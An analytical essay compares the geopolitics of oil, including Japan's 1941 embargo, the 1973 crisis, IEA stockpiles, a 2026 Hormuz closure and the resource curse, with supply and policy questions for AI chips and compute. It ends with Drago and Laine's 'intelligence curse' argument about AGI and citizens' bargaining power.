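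Japanese planners thought their reserves would last about two years in peacetime and perhaps 18 months in a major war, so each month of negotiation left less fuel for fighting if the talks failed. By 12 September the war minister was telling students to save fuel, according to a document held by JACAR, a Japanese historical archive. In October Admiral Osami Nagano, the head of the naval staff, told other leaders that the navy was using 400 tons of oil an hour.

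Japan could probably have regained its oil supply by withdrawing from China and Indochina, as the United States demanded, but its leaders refused. They decided to seize the Dutch oilfields, and on 7 December 1941 Japan attacked the American fleet at Pearl Harbor, in Hawaii, so that it could not interfere.

Japanese forces captured the oilfields and soon repaired many of the damaged wells. But the oil still had to cross thousands of kilometres of sea. American submarines and aircraft sank the tankers, and by the spring of 1945 almost no oil was reaching Japan.

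### Copeland and Meierding on trade, oil and war

Liberals have long argued that trade makes war less likely because both sides have something to lose. Realists reply that it makes countries dependent on one another, and therefore afraid. In *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015), the political scientist Dale Copeland argues that either can happen, depending on what leaders expect. A dependent country has good reason to stay peaceful if it expects trade to continue. If it expects to be cut off, it may fight before it becomes weaker. A simplified version of the argument is:

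value of staying at peace = p × B − (1 − p) × C

Here p is the chance that trade continues, B is the benefit if it does, and C is the loss if it stops. Suppose B is 10, C is 100 and leaders value a war at −30. If they put the chance of continued trade at 90 per cent, peace is worth −1 and they prefer it. At 50 per cent, peace is worth −45 and they prefer war. They switch to preferring war when p falls below about 64 per cent. If C were only 20, however, they would choose peace even if they were certain that trade would end, so pessimism about trade is dangerous mainly when combined with heavy dependence on it.

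Japan in 1941 fits this theory well, and Copeland traces the pessimism of Japan's leaders to the trade barriers of the Depression. But the United States stopped selling Japan oil because Japan kept invading its neighbours, so Japan could have raised p by ending the invasions. The theory explains why the embargo made war more attractive, but not why Japan's leaders ruled out that option.

Emily Meierding argues in *The Oil Wars Myth* (2020) that countries rarely fight for oil itself. An invasion can wreck wells and pipelines, the local population may resist, other governments may retaliate, and foreign companies may refuse to invest. Buying oil is nearly always cheaper. She looked at conflicts between 1912 and 2010 and found none in which a country attacked mainly to enrich itself with another's oil. On this view, Japan seized the Dutch fields in desperation, to keep fighting a war it had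 begun for other reasons.

Copeland and Meierding disagree less than this might suggest, because Meierding mainly rejects greed as a motive, whereas Copeland's argument is about fear of losing a supply. On either account, the American government faced a bad choice in 1941. Continuing to sell Japan oil would support its conquest of China, but stopping would set a deadline by which Japan had to give way or fight.

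### How states protect their oil supply

Kelanic, in *Black Gold and Blackmail* (2020), asks why great powers fear losing their oil at all, since importers can usually switch suppliers. Her answer is that a blockade can stop all of a country's imports, whoever sells them. Defense Priorities' *The Petroleum Paradox* (2016), a summary of her earlier article, adds that a shortage threatens the armed forces as well as the economy. She describes three strategies, in rising order of cost:

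1. Self-sufficiency: the state stores oil, uses less of it or produces more at home.
2. Indirect control: it keeps oil-producing countries friendly, for instance through alliances.
3. Direct control: it conquers territory that has oil.

The choice depends on how easily an enemy could interrupt the country's oil imports and on its petroleum deficit, which is the gap between what it produces and what its strategy requires. Kelanic expects conquest only when the deficit is large and the imports are easy to stop. Britain in 1914 and Japan in 1941 both had large deficits. Britain's navy controlled the sea routes, so influence in Persia and a reserve were enough, but hostile navies could cut off Japan's imports.

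Kelanic tested this on 11 full cases and two shorter ones from Germany, Britain, the United States and Japan, according to a review from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO). The cases are enough to show that the explanation is plausible. But few ended in conquest, so it is hard to separate fear about oil from the other ambitions of governments such as Japan's.

Germany's experience shows that self-sufficiency in oil can be expensive. The country had plenty of coal but little oil, and its chemists had learned to turn coal into petrol by treating it with hydrogen at high pressure. In 1933 the Nazi government guaranteed IG Farben, a chemical company, a price for this fuel, which cost several times as much as imported petrol. By early 1944 synthetic plants supplied more than half of Germany's oil and over 90 per cent of its aviation fuel.

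These plants were safe from a British blockade but vulnerable to bombing. The Allies began attacking them in earnest in May 1944, and by September production of aviation fuel had fallen by more than 90 per cent. Substitution had also made Germany more able to start a war, so reducing a country's vulnerability does not necessarily make it more peaceful.

### "Digital oil" and government stakes in chip companies

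In "Digital oil", Russell and McGravey recommend that the United States apply lessons from its history of oil policy to chips and AI. They see the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidises American chip factories, as a first step. They also want international regulatory bodies, policies to keep the domestic market stable, and rules on the ethical use of AI and the environmental effects of making chips.

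The oil comparison works well for the supply of chips but helps much less with the dangers of AI itself, because a government that has secured plenty of chips still has to decide what people may do with them. Oil also has no obvious equivalent to a model that behaves in ways its developer did not intend.

Governments have begun to buy shares in companies again, as Britain did in 1914. In August 2025 the American government agreed to take about 10 per cent of Intel, a struggling American chipmaker, for $8.9 billion, most of which it had already promised as grants. Officials defended the deal much as Churchill had defended his, saying that taxpayers should share in the value their money created. But the government took no board seat, agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters, and gained no guaranteed supply of chips.

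A deal from the previous month is closer to the Anglo-Persian purchase. The Defense Department agreed to buy $400 million of preferred stock in MP Materials, which mines rare earths in California, and became its largest shareholder. It also guaranteed a minimum price for ten years and buyers for all the magnets from a new factory. MP Materials needed the minimum price because cheap Chinese production could have put it out of business, whereas Britain in 1914 wanted protection from high prices.

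The US government has relied on ordinary contracts with AI developers. In July 2025 the Defense Department announced agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. These let it use the companies' models but gave it no shares or veto. Anglo-Persian accepted British government control because it was nearly bankrupt and the navy was its most important customer. The leading AI companies have many other investors and customers, so a military contract gives the US government much less power over them.

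Like Anglo-Persian, Intel is a weaker company that a government supported to avoid depending on a stronger one. Churchill could order more Persian oil if Shell raised its price, but American AI companies cannot yet switch most of their orders to Intel. The strongest chipmaker, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), is well ahead in making the most advanced chips.

### Dependence on Taiwan

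TSMC makes roughly 90 per cent of the world's most advanced chips, including nearly all the AI chips designed by the American company Nvidia, and it makes them mostly in Taiwan. This arrangement breaks all three of Churchill's rules, because production is concentrated on one island, no competitor could quickly replace TSMC, and the island lies about 160 kilometres from China, which claims it as its territory.

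The United States is very vulnerable by Kelanic's measures. It needs far more advanced chips than it makes, and China could interrupt the supply without attacking any chip shipments. Taiwan imports almost all of its energy and stores less than two weeks' supply of natural gas, which generates much of its electricity. A blockade that cut off fuel could therefore shut down the chip factories.

Kelanic's theory would suggest conquest as a possible response to such vulnerability, but conquest would work even less well for chips than for oil. Japanese engineers could repair a captured oil well and pump from it, but an army that captured TSMC's factories would still need Dutch machines, Japanese chemicals, American software and the cooperation of thousands of engineers. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most important machines, could disable them remotely. Meierding's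 reasons for doubting that conquest is worthwhile all apply more strongly to chips. China might still attack Taiwan for political reasons, or to deny the chips to others.

This leaves the two cheaper strategies, and the American government is pursuing both. Subsidies have helped bring TSMC factories to Arizona, where they have begun making advanced chips. Campanella and Haigh (2025), who call chips and the data they support "the oil of the future", suggest that the United States could also use tariffs to protect its producers of simpler chips from subsidised Chinese competition. The Pax Silica coalition is a form of indirect control, since it tries to keep the countries that supply minerals, machines and chips on the American side. HIIA's *Pax Silica*, from a Hungarian foreign policy institute, argues that removing every weakness would take "total domination of every phase of production".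 Churchill's standard was much easier to meet, since he wanted enough alternatives to survive the loss of any one of them.

China has its own shortage of advanced chips, partly because the United States restricts sales to it. Copeland's argument implies that Chinese leaders have less to lose from a conflict if they expect to be cut off for good. So far they have mostly chosen self-sufficiency, as Germany did with synthetic fuel. Modern Diplomacy's *The Weaponisation of Supply Chains* reports that the Trump administration relaxed its restrictions in early 2026, but that no Nvidia chips had reached China by mid-May, partly because the Chinese government favoured domestic makers such as Huawei.

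China can also retaliate in a way that Japan could not. Japan's main export to the United States was raw silk, which nylon was already replacing, whereas China dominates the processing of minerals that factories everywhere need. *Tech War 2.0* (Teer, 2025) argues that China forced the American government to bargain over technology controls by sharply cutting mineral exports during 2025. A country that can retaliate has less reason to see an embargo as a choice between surrender and war.

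### Chips keep working after a cut-off

Oil is used up when an army burns it, but a data centre can use the same chips for years. If 9 per cent of a country's AI chips failed each year and it could replace none of them, it would still have about 75 per cent of its original computing power after three years, and it could keep running every model it already had. Japan's planners estimated that their country would have had no oil left by then.

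The country would fall behind, however. If a rival started with the same amount of computing power and doubled it every year, it would have eight times as much as the country after three years. Storing spare chips would help less than storing oil does, because chips go out of date. Missiles and drones are an exception because their chips are destroyed with them, but most use simpler chips that more countries can make.

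An embargo on AI chips would therefore be easier to impose than an oil embargo, because so few companies make the chips, but it would take effect more slowly. The delay would give the embargoed country time to negotiate or build its own chip factories, and its leaders would not face a date after which their forces could no longer move. They might still act early if they believed that a rival with ten times the computing power could soon dominate them.

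## The 1973 oil embargo and the response of importing countries

In 1973 Arab exporters cut off oil to the United States, as the United States had done to Japan in 1941. The importing countries responded with shared stockpiles and a lasting effort to use less foreign oil. Both responses have counterparts in proposals for AI chips.

### From Texas regulators to OPEC

For about forty years from the 1930s, a state regulator called the Texas Railroad Commission greatly influenced the world price of oil. It limited how much Texan producers could pump each month to prevent a glut from driving down the price. This left spare capacity that the United States could use when another supplier failed. In the Middle East, the Seven Sisters made similar decisions. They ran the oilfields under long concessions and set a "posted price", the official value of a barrel used to calculate the tax they paid to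 the host government.

In August 1960 Standard Oil of New Jersey cut its posted prices without consulting the governments whose income depended on them. The next month Iran, Iraq, Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and Venezuela founded the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC). They modelled it on the Texas Railroad Commission, but it could do little in its first decade because the oil companies still decided how much to produce.

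Oil exporters gained bargaining power in the early 1970s. In 1970 Libya restricted the output of Occidental Petroleum, an American company with few other sources of oil, until the company accepted a higher price and more tax. Other governments then demanded similar terms. In 1972 the Texas commission let wells run at full capacity to meet American demand, which left the country with no spare production capacity. By 1973 the United States imported about a third of the oil it used.

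### The embargo of October 1973 to March 1974

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973. Ten days later the Gulf members of OPEC raised the posted price by 70 per cent, to just over $5 a barrel, without the companies' agreement. On 17 October the Arab producers decided to cut output by 5 per cent a month until Israel left the territory it had occupied in 1967. After President Nixon asked Congress for $2.2 billion in aid for Israel, the Arab producers stopped selling oil to the United States. RAND lists the Netherlands, Portugal and South Africa as the other targets. OPEC as a body did not impose the embargo, and Iran, a non-Arab member, kept selling oil to everyone.

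By December Arab output had fallen by about 5 million barrels a day. Other producers made up little of this, leaving the world roughly 7 per cent short of its usual production. The worst of the shortage was brief, because the Arab producers began to relax their cuts around the end of the year. The political scientist Jeff Colgan puts the disruption at only 2 to 4 per cent of world output. Yet the posted price reached $11.65 in January 1974, four times its level the previous summer, and stayed high after most of the Arab producers ended the embargo against the United States in March.

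The embargo seems to have influenced other countries more than the ones it targeted. In November 1973 the European Community and Japan called on Israel to end its occupation. The United States kept arming Israel, though it also worked hard to negotiate troop withdrawals. Israel still held most of the occupied territory when the embargo ended. The long queues at American petrol stations owed much to the government's price controls, which kept prices too low for demand to match supply.

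### The price effect of a small shortage

The short-run price elasticity of demand measures how much less people buy when the price rises. An elasticity of −0.05 means that a 1 per cent rise in price reduces consumption by about 0.05 per cent over the next few months. Dividing a 5 per cent shortfall by 0.05 gives a price rise of 100 per cent, but this shortcut works well only for small changes. If the elasticity stays the same as the price climbs, the calculation is:

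new price / old price = (new quantity / old quantity)^(1 / elasticity) = 0.95^(−20) ≈ 2.8

A 5 per cent shortfall would therefore almost triple the price. Economists' estimates of the elasticity vary, and the answer depends heavily on which one is right:

| Fall in consumption | Price rise if elasticity is −0.05 | Price rise if elasticity is −0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 per cent | 50 per cent | 22 per cent |
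| 5 per cent | 179 per cent | 67 per cent |
| 8 per cent | 430 per cent | 130 per cent |

With a price elasticity of demand of −0.05, a 7 per cent shortfall implies a price about 4.3 times as high, close to what happened in 1973. The match is partly luck, because exporting governments chose the new posted price and buyers who feared worse to come were hoarding oil. But the calculation explains why the exporters could quadruple the price without losing many sales at first.

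### Why a targeted embargo leaks

In 1973, oil companies sent non-Arab oil to the embargoed countries and Arab oil elsewhere. Suppose Saudi Arabia stops selling a million barrels a day to the United States and sells them to Japan instead. Japan then needs a million fewer barrels a day from Iran, and Iran can sell those to the United States. The tankers travel further, but both importers still get the same amount of oil.

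Arab exporters had already tried an embargo in 1967, against the United States, Britain and West Germany. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *The oil weapon*, it failed partly because they did not cut production, and the targets went on receiving Arab oil. The 1973 embargo hurt because exporters also cut production, but this raised the price for every importer. The Oxford Institute for Energy Studies' *The Oil Weapon* identifies two main problems with such embargoes: they inevitably damage friendly countries, and frightened importers will pay almost any price to reduce their dependence, which eventually lowers the exporters' revenue.

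### How much power OPEC has

The crisis gave OPEC a reputation as a cartel, a group of sellers that agree to restrict output to keep the price up. In *Does OPEC Matter?*, an exchange published by Levi, Colgan argues that there is no good evidence that OPEC acts as one. OPEC did not set formal production quotas until 1982, and Colgan found that its members as a group exceeded them 96 per cent of the time between then and 2009. Changes in the quotas explained less than 2 per cent of the monthly changes in the main members' output. He also found that members did not extract their oil more slowly than other countries, after allowing for the size of their reserves, the risk to investors and similar factors.

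Levi pointed out in an earlier critique for the Council on Foreign Relations that cheating proves little, because ministers can set quotas low, expecting members to exceed them. He found the weak link between quotas and output more persuasive. Colgan does not deny that Saudi Arabia, which usually keeps spare capacity, may influence the price on its own. His data also end before the exporters' largest joint cut, in April 2020, when OPEC, Russia and several other countries agreed to remove 9.7 million barrels a day from the market. But the pandemic had reduced demand so much that many of them would have had to produce less anyway. The Cato Institute (2023) describes OPEC as "more a political club than an effective oil cartel", which is fair for most years but not for every crisis.

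Even if producers rarely have the power to coerce, those who control later stages of the supply chain might. Hughes and Long (2015), in *Reconceptualizing the Link between Energy and Security*, examined production, refining and transport, and concluded that control of the sea matters most. In 1942 German submarines badly disrupted Allied tankers, but only until the Allies learned to sink them. The American navy, by contrast, became strong enough to cut off almost all of Japan's oil. Hughes and Long inferred that a country can interrupt supplies for a time through surprise or favourable geography, but that only the United States and its main allies could do so on a large scale for long. They thought Saudi Arabia and Iran had relatively little leverage.

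### What the importers did

In November 1974 a group of industrial countries founded the International Energy Agency (IEA), which has no connection with the nuclear inspectorate. France stayed out until 1992, partly to avoid antagonising the Arab producers. The agency's founding agreement had several parts:

- Stocks: each member must hold emergency oil equal to a set number of days of net imports, first 60 and later 90.
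- Restraint: if the group loses 7 per cent of its supply, every member must reduce demand by the same proportion.
- Sharing: members with more than their allotted share must pass oil to those with less, so that an embargo against one of them becomes a smaller shortage for all.

The sharing rules were a response to the selective embargo, but the agency never triggered them in its first fifty years. Members preferred to release stocks together, which they did five times between 1991 and 2022. A release adds oil to the world market, so it helps every importer without anyone having to decide how to divide the oil.

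Slower changes did more to weaken OPEC. In 1975 Congress required carmakers to roughly double the fuel economy of new cars within ten years. France replaced oil-fired power stations with nuclear ones. High prices made it worthwhile to develop expensive fields in Alaska and the North Sea. OPEC's output fell by about half between 1973 and 1985, and the price collapsed the following year. The exporters had a few very profitable years but lost some of their future customers. OPEC's share of the market was nearly 50 per cent in the mid-1970s and still only a little above 30 per cent in 2016, according to Fortune (2016).

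### The 2026 war and the Strait of Hormuz

The war between Iran and the United States and Israel that began on 28 February 2026 was the hardest test of this system. Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow exit from the Persian Gulf, to normal tanker traffic. The Energy Transitions Commission's *Lessons on Energy Security after the Hormuz Crisis* (2026) reports that about 18 million barrels a day, a fifth of world supply, had been passing through the strait. Pipelines that bypass it, emergency stocks and oil already stored on ships reduced the immediate gap to around 11 million barrels a day. Over March, world supply fell by about 8 per cent, or 8 million barrels a day, almost twice the peak loss of 1973.

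The price rose much less than it had then. The IEA's *The Middle East and Global Energy Markets* records that crude peaked in late April at a little over 60 per cent above its pre-war level. If consumption had fallen by the full 8 per cent, an elasticity of −0.05 would imply a price more than five times the pre-war level. At the same elasticity, a 60 per cent rise fits a fall in consumption of only about 2.3 per cent. Stored oil seems to have filled much of the gap, and the amount of oil in storage and at sea happened to be near a record when the war began.

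Emergency stocks were part of that cushion. On 11 March the IEA's 32 members agreed unanimously to release 400 million barrels, more than ever before. Members in Asia and Oceania made their stocks available at once, and those in Europe and the Americas followed from the end of the month, according to the IEA (2026). By 7 October about 325 million barrels had reached the market, as Xinhua's *IEA members support accelerating release of about 100 mln barrels* (2026) reported, and governments still held around 1.1 billion. The oil delivered by then averaged about 1.5 million barrels a day, less than a fifth of the shortfall in March. In November Sputnik's *Global Market Lost 2.8Bln Barrels of Oil Due to Middle East Crisis* (2026) reported the IEA's estimate that 2.8 billion barrels had been lost since the war began, seven times the planned release.

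The IEA's head, Fatih Birol, said in a podcast quoted by Fortune (2026) that "the cure is opening up the Strait of Hormuz," but the stocks bought time for exporters to find other routes. By October the Gulf's crude exports had recovered to more than 80 per cent of their pre-war level, and world supply exceeded demand for the first time since the war began. According to Waters, in *IEA suggests oil market is straightening out*, the strait itself was still carrying only 11.8 million barrels a day, compared with about 20 million before the war.

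Diesel remained scarce because the wars in Iran and Ukraine had damaged refineries, and crude reserves could not make up for the lost refining capacity. The shortage strained relations among importers. Abnett and Hansen (2026) reported in *IEA to accelerate oil reserve release* that President Trump had warned he might ban exports of American diesel unless other governments released more of their own. The G7, a group of large industrial democracies, then agreed to release 100 million barrels of crude and diesel. The threat worked, but the United States had led the creation of the IEA and was now threatening fellow members.

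The war also undermines part of Hughes and Long's argument. They were right that transport is the weak point, but Iran disrupted the Gulf's exports for more than eight months against the strongest navy in the world, far longer than their account would suggest. Shipowners and insurers stay away once an attacker has hit a few tankers, so a navy has to protect nearly all of them. *The Myth of the Iranian Oil Weapon*, an earlier comment from the Oxford Institute for Energy Studies, had argued that Iran could not use oil this way for long, though it was right that the weapon would be indiscriminate. About 80 per cent of the oil passing through the strait in 2025 was bound for Asia, including China, which buys most of Iran's own exports.

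### A reserve of compute

A reserve of AI chips is the obvious counterpart to an oil stockpile, but the 90-day rule makes little sense for it. An oil reserve replaces lost imports until it runs out. Suppose a country normally imports enough chips to double its computing power every year, and it stores 90 days' worth. If a blockade began, it could install the stored chips and have about 25 per cent more computing power than before, and it would keep that gain for years.

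Chips are also far more expensive to store than oil. A barrel of oil that has spent ten years in a salt cavern is as useful as a new one. If the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every two years, a $30,000 chip that has sat in a warehouse for four years does the work of a new one costing $7,500, and probably uses more electricity. A government would have to replace its reserve constantly, and users would be unable to use the chips while they were in storage.

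A better reserve is the right to take over machines that are already running. In an emergency, a government could require data centres to serve hospitals, power companies or the armed forces before advertising and entertainment. American law already lets the government put defence orders first in many industries. This would resemble oil rationing, except that a data centre isn't used up like fuel, so it can return to its ordinary customers when the emergency ends.

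Compute depends on some supplies that a blockade could cut off. Data centres need constant electricity, and chip factories use helium for cooling. The Energy Transitions Commission notes that the Gulf produces about 39 per cent of the world's helium and exports much of it through the Strait of Hormuz. Storing a few months' worth of helium and fuel near the chip factories might protect the supply of compute more cheaply than stockpiling chips.

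### A chip cartel and the Pax Silica coalition

A cartel in chips would differ from OPEC because its members would sell different things. Saudi Arabia, OPEC's largest producer, accounts for about 13 per cent of the world's crude, and a buyer it turns away can go to Iraq or Brazil. ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the lithography machines that TSMC, in Taiwan, uses to make chips, and neither company can replace the other. If the Netherlands withheld the machines, Taiwan could not profit by selling them instead, as an oil exporter can by selling more when its partners cut back.

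This makes withholding much easier, because a single government may be able to do it alone. It also makes an alliance more fragile, since any member that controls an essential stage can hold up the others. The companies don't want to restrict sales for political reasons, so governments have to make them do it. Colgan's tests suggest judging such an arrangement by comparing what members sell with what they would have sold without it, since an official list of restrictions, like an OPEC quota, is little evidence that they are selling less.

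Before the war, CSIS counted ten signatories to the Pax Silica declaration, including Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, which offer money and energy. Like the IEA's members, the Pax Silica coalition's members want protection from a hostile supplier. But the IEA's founders specified how much oil each country had to store and how they would share a shortage. The Pax Silica declaration states common aims but imposes no comparable duties.

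Without such rules, a member that ran short of chips would depend on American goodwill. The argument over diesel shows that goodwill might offer little protection in a crisis, when every government is under pressure to supply its own voters first. A sharing formula for chips would be harder to write than one for oil, because members would have to agree on which chips count as equivalent. They could start by promising to give notice and consult one another before restricting sales to other members.

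### Is compute interchangeable?

In some ways computing power is easier to substitute than oil. A company in Brazil can rent chips in Finland within minutes, without having to ship anything. If it runs an open-weight model, it can often move to another data centre with little trouble. An embargo on chips can therefore leak as the 1973 oil embargo did, because a country that cannot buy chips may still rent them abroad, directly or through a front company. The embargo has to cover rentals as well, though a supplier can end a rental at any moment.

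Computing power for training a frontier model is harder to substitute than oil. The chips need to be similar and have very fast connections between them, and developers write software that suits one manufacturer's chips. Switching to another make can take months of work and may still give worse results. Refineries have a milder version of this problem when they switch to a different kind of crude. A hundred small data centres also can't easily replace one large one with the same total capacity.

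Distrust also limits which suppliers a government will use. It may refuse to run military software on foreign chips, which could contain hidden weaknesses, or in a data centre abroad, where the host could interfere. The comparison with oil is therefore fairly good for everyday use of AI but poor for frontier training and secret work, where an embargo would hurt most because the target has the fewest alternatives.

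### Data centres in the Gulf

Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have been spending oil income on data centres, hoping to sell compute to the world. American companies have reasons to be interested. *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer*, published by AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf states, cites a Gallup poll in which 70 per cent of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their area. It also says that electricity grids are short of capacity and that the United States imports most of its large transformers.

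CSIS calls the resulting relationship "asymmetric interdependence". The United States would rely on the Gulf states for energy, money and sites, and they would rely on the United States for chips. When the American government approved sales of advanced Nvidia chips to an Emirati and a Saudi company in late 2025, it attached strict security and reporting conditions. AGSI's *A Gulf-European Pathway to Middle Power AI* notes that American restrictions also limit which customers Gulf data centres can serve. Saudi Arabia has much less control over who uses American chips on its soil than over who buys its oil.

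Before the war, CSIS warned that Iran and its allies might attack data centres as they had attacked oil installations. Iran attacked data centres in 2026. AGSI reports that in September the Emirates was reconsidering the design of its main AI campus and might spread the buildings out and protect them better, although the company G42 said construction was going as planned. Gulf investors are also putting more money into Europe. An Emirati fund has joined French partners in a plan for up to 3 gigawatts of data centres in France, and the Emirates announced a €40 billion package for Germany that includes about 1 gigawatt more.

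When Iran damages an oil export terminal, the oil stays underground and the owner can sell it later, but an attack that destroys a data centre also destroys its chips, and the owner may need the American government's permission to replace them. Customers elsewhere lose less if they keep copies of their data and other data centres have room. Companies that rent computers in the Gulf can leave, while the oilfields cannot be moved, so data centres are unlikely to give Gulf governments the kind of leverage that oil did.

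## Oil revenue and the power of governments over citizens

Oil income also changed how governments dealt with their own people. Political scientists have long argued that rulers who can fund their governments with oil revenue have less need to bargain with taxpayers. In 2025 Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine extended this argument to AI in an essay series, *The Intelligence Curse*.

### How oil income can replace taxpayers

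Economic rent is income beyond the cost of producing something and a normal profit on it. If a barrel of oil costs $10 to produce and sells for $70, most of the $60 difference is rent. A rentier state draws much of its revenue from rents that foreigners pay. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, set out how such income might keep an undemocratic government in power:

1. The government sells oil abroad or taxes the companies that do. The industry employs few people, so the government needs little from most of its citizens.
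2. It keeps taxes low, and people who pay little tax have less reason to demand a say in how it spends the money.
3. It spends some of the income on jobs and favours, which makes people less eager for change.
4. It uses its wealth to stop merchants, civic groups and others from becoming independent enough to organise opposition.
5. It pays for stronger security forces in case all this fails.

Ross added that ordinary economic growth tends to educate people and give them specialised jobs, which makes them better able to organise, whereas growth from oil may not.

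The link between taxes and representation comes from the history of England and France, where monarchs who wanted more revenue had to make concessions. Some specialists doubt that it applies elsewhere. John Waterbury, whom Ross quotes, saw little evidence that taxation in the Middle East had led to demands for democracy, though harsh taxes had caused revolts.

### Does oil keep dictators in power?

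Ross tested the argument on 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He scored each country's democracy from 0 to 10 and compared the score with fuel exports' share of its economy five years earlier. After allowing for income, religion, past government and other factors, he estimated that depending on oil as much as Nigeria or Kuwait did lowered a country's score by about 1.5 points. Exports of food and other crops had no such effect, which fits the theory because farming spreads income among many more people.

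The estimated damage to democracy was greatest in poor countries. In a country of 20 million people, a new oilfield exporting $10 billion a year would lower the democracy score by 0.93 points if the average income was $800, but by only 0.16 if it was $8,000. Ross noted that large oil discoveries had no discernible effect on democracy in Norway, Britain or the United States.

When Ross took account of how much revenue each government raised from taxes on incomes, profits and sales, the estimated effect of oil fell by 17 per cent. Low taxation may therefore explain part of the pattern, but not most of it. Ross also reported in a footnote that oil no longer had a statistically significant effect when he used a method that essentially compares each country with its own past. The apparent effect of oil may instead reflect other differences between countries that he had not measured.

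Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, used data going back to 1800 to test whether democracy declined as resource income rose in 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals. They found that pattern in only eight. In 19 countries democracy and resource income rose together, and in 26 there was no clear relationship. They concluded that there was no "resource curse", the name scholars give to the harm that resource wealth seems to do to a country's politics and economy.

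Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and disagreed. They pointed out that an oil-rich dictatorship can become slightly more democratic and still fall far behind similar countries without oil. They also argued that oil could not have enriched most governments before the 1970s, because foreign companies kept much of the rent. By one estimate that they cite, nationalisation and similar measures raised governments' share of oil profits from 50 per cent in the early 1960s to 98 per cent by 1974. The annual chance that a country would become a democracy changed at about the same time:

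| Oil income per person | 1940–1980 | 1981–2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $100 | 1.67 per cent | 3.70 per cent |
| Over $100 | 1.74 per cent | 1.56 per cent |
| Over $500 | 1.90 per cent | 0.74 per cent |

At 3.70 per cent a year, the chance of at least one transition in 22 years is about 56 per cent (1 − 0.963^22). At 1.56 per cent a year it is 29 per cent, and at 0.74 per cent it is 15 per cent.

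Andersen and Ross make the stronger argument about timing, though they acknowledge they cannot prove that nationalisation was the cause. Oil prices rose steeply in the same decade, which would have enriched governments anyway. By their estimate, oil explains only about 4.5 per cent of the changes in democracy within authoritarian oil states after 1984. Latin America is one regional exception. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* cites Thad Dunning's finding that dictatorships there with oil were more likely to become democracies than those without it.

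In a later review, *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, Ross (2013) still saw robust evidence that oil helps authoritarian governments last longer. Studies that he and Andersen cite found no effect, on average, on countries that were already democracies.

### Oil-rich revolutionaries and war

A ruler who does not fear his own citizens can also take more risks abroad. *Oil and Revolutionary Governments* (Colgan 2010) studied military disputes between 1945 and 2001, from threats of force to full wars. It defined petrostates as countries whose net oil exports bring in at least 10 per cent of national income. Petrostates got into an average of 0.69 disputes a year, compared with 0.44 for other countries. *Petro-Aggression*, also by Colgan, notes that there was hardly any gap before about 1970, which matches the timing Andersen and Ross found for democracy.

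Revolutionary governments account for much of the gap. Colgan counted a government as revolutionary if its leader took power through force or mass protest and then radically changed society, such as by transforming property ownership or the role of religion. Revolutionary petrostates were more than three times as likely as other states to start a dispute. Colgan argues that revolutions tend to bring risk-takers to power, and that oil money then protects them from the consequences of failure. Saddam Hussein led Iraq into two disastrous wars and stayed in power after both. In Libya, Muammar Qaddafi spent up to a quarter of the country's revenue on the military in some years, according to the Wilson Center's *Petro-Aggression*, and ruled for four decades.

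Oil had little or no effect in states without a revolutionary government, because exporters also lose money when war interrupts trade. The finding rests on only 125 years of revolutionary rule across all petrostates combined, so a few aggressive governments, such as Iraq's and Libya's, may have influenced it heavily.

### Norway, Equatorial Guinea and Alaska

Norway had been a stable democracy for more than sixty years, with honest officials and a free press, when companies found oil there in 1969. The state takes 78 per cent of oil companies' profits in tax and owns large stakes in the fields. Since 1996 it has paid this income into a public fund that invests only abroad. As a rule, the government may spend about 3 per cent of the fund's value each year, which is roughly the fund's expected return after inflation.

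Drago and Laine value Norway's oil fund at more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 for each Norwegian. Three per cent of that is $51 billion a year, or about $9,000 a person. Norwegians still pay income tax and a 25 per cent sales tax, which together with other ordinary taxes cover most of the budget. Norway therefore became rich from oil while its government continued to depend largely on taxpayers. Steinar Holden, an economist who advised the finance ministry, doubts that countries without Norway's institutions could easily copy it.

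Equatorial Guinea had no such protection when companies found large amounts of oil offshore in the 1990s. Teodoro Obiang had already ruled for more than a decade, and his small circle took control of the income. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote, compare the country with Oman, also an autocracy. Both countries earned slightly more than $8,000 per person each year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, but in Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog argue that autocrats share oil income when they fear a revolt, and Oman's sultan faced a serious rebellion until the mid-1970s.

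Alaska gives some of its oil income directly to residents. In 1976 its voters amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of oil royalties into the Alaska Permanent Fund. The fund has paid nearly every resident an annual dividend since 1982, and the 2025 dividend was $1,000. The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found that the payments did not reduce overall employment, though more people worked part-time.

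Alaska abolished its income tax in 1980 and relied on oil revenue instead, although residents could still vote. The annual dividend that the state pays residents from its oil fund has proved less secure than it looked. In 2016 the governor cut it by about half to help close a budget gap, and the state's supreme court ruled the next year that politicians could decide the amount annually.

### The "intelligence curse"

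Drago and Laine argue that AGI, AI able to do nearly all human work, would affect governments and companies much as oil affects rentier states:

1. AI does most jobs better and more cheaply than people, so companies stop hiring.
2. Governments collect less tax from wages and more from AI developers and the companies that use their systems.
3. Education, roads and welfare no longer bring in more revenue by making people productive, so governments have less reason to pay for them.
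4. A government that taxes AI heavily to support its citizens risks falling behind countries that do not.
5. People who cannot earn a living also cannot bargain by withholding their work, and they come to depend on the goodwill of those who control AI.

They expect this curse to be stronger than the oil curse. Oil runs out, which gives rulers a reason to develop other industries, but AI would keep improving. Rulers of an oil state also still need people to serve as soldiers and officials, while AI might eventually do those jobs.

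One objection is that people will always want humans for some jobs, such as teaching. Drago and Laine reply that parents without incomes could not pay teachers, and that governments would have little reason to pay them. They also do not think companies would have to keep ordinary people rich enough to be customers, because the owners of AI, land, energy and robots could trade with one another.

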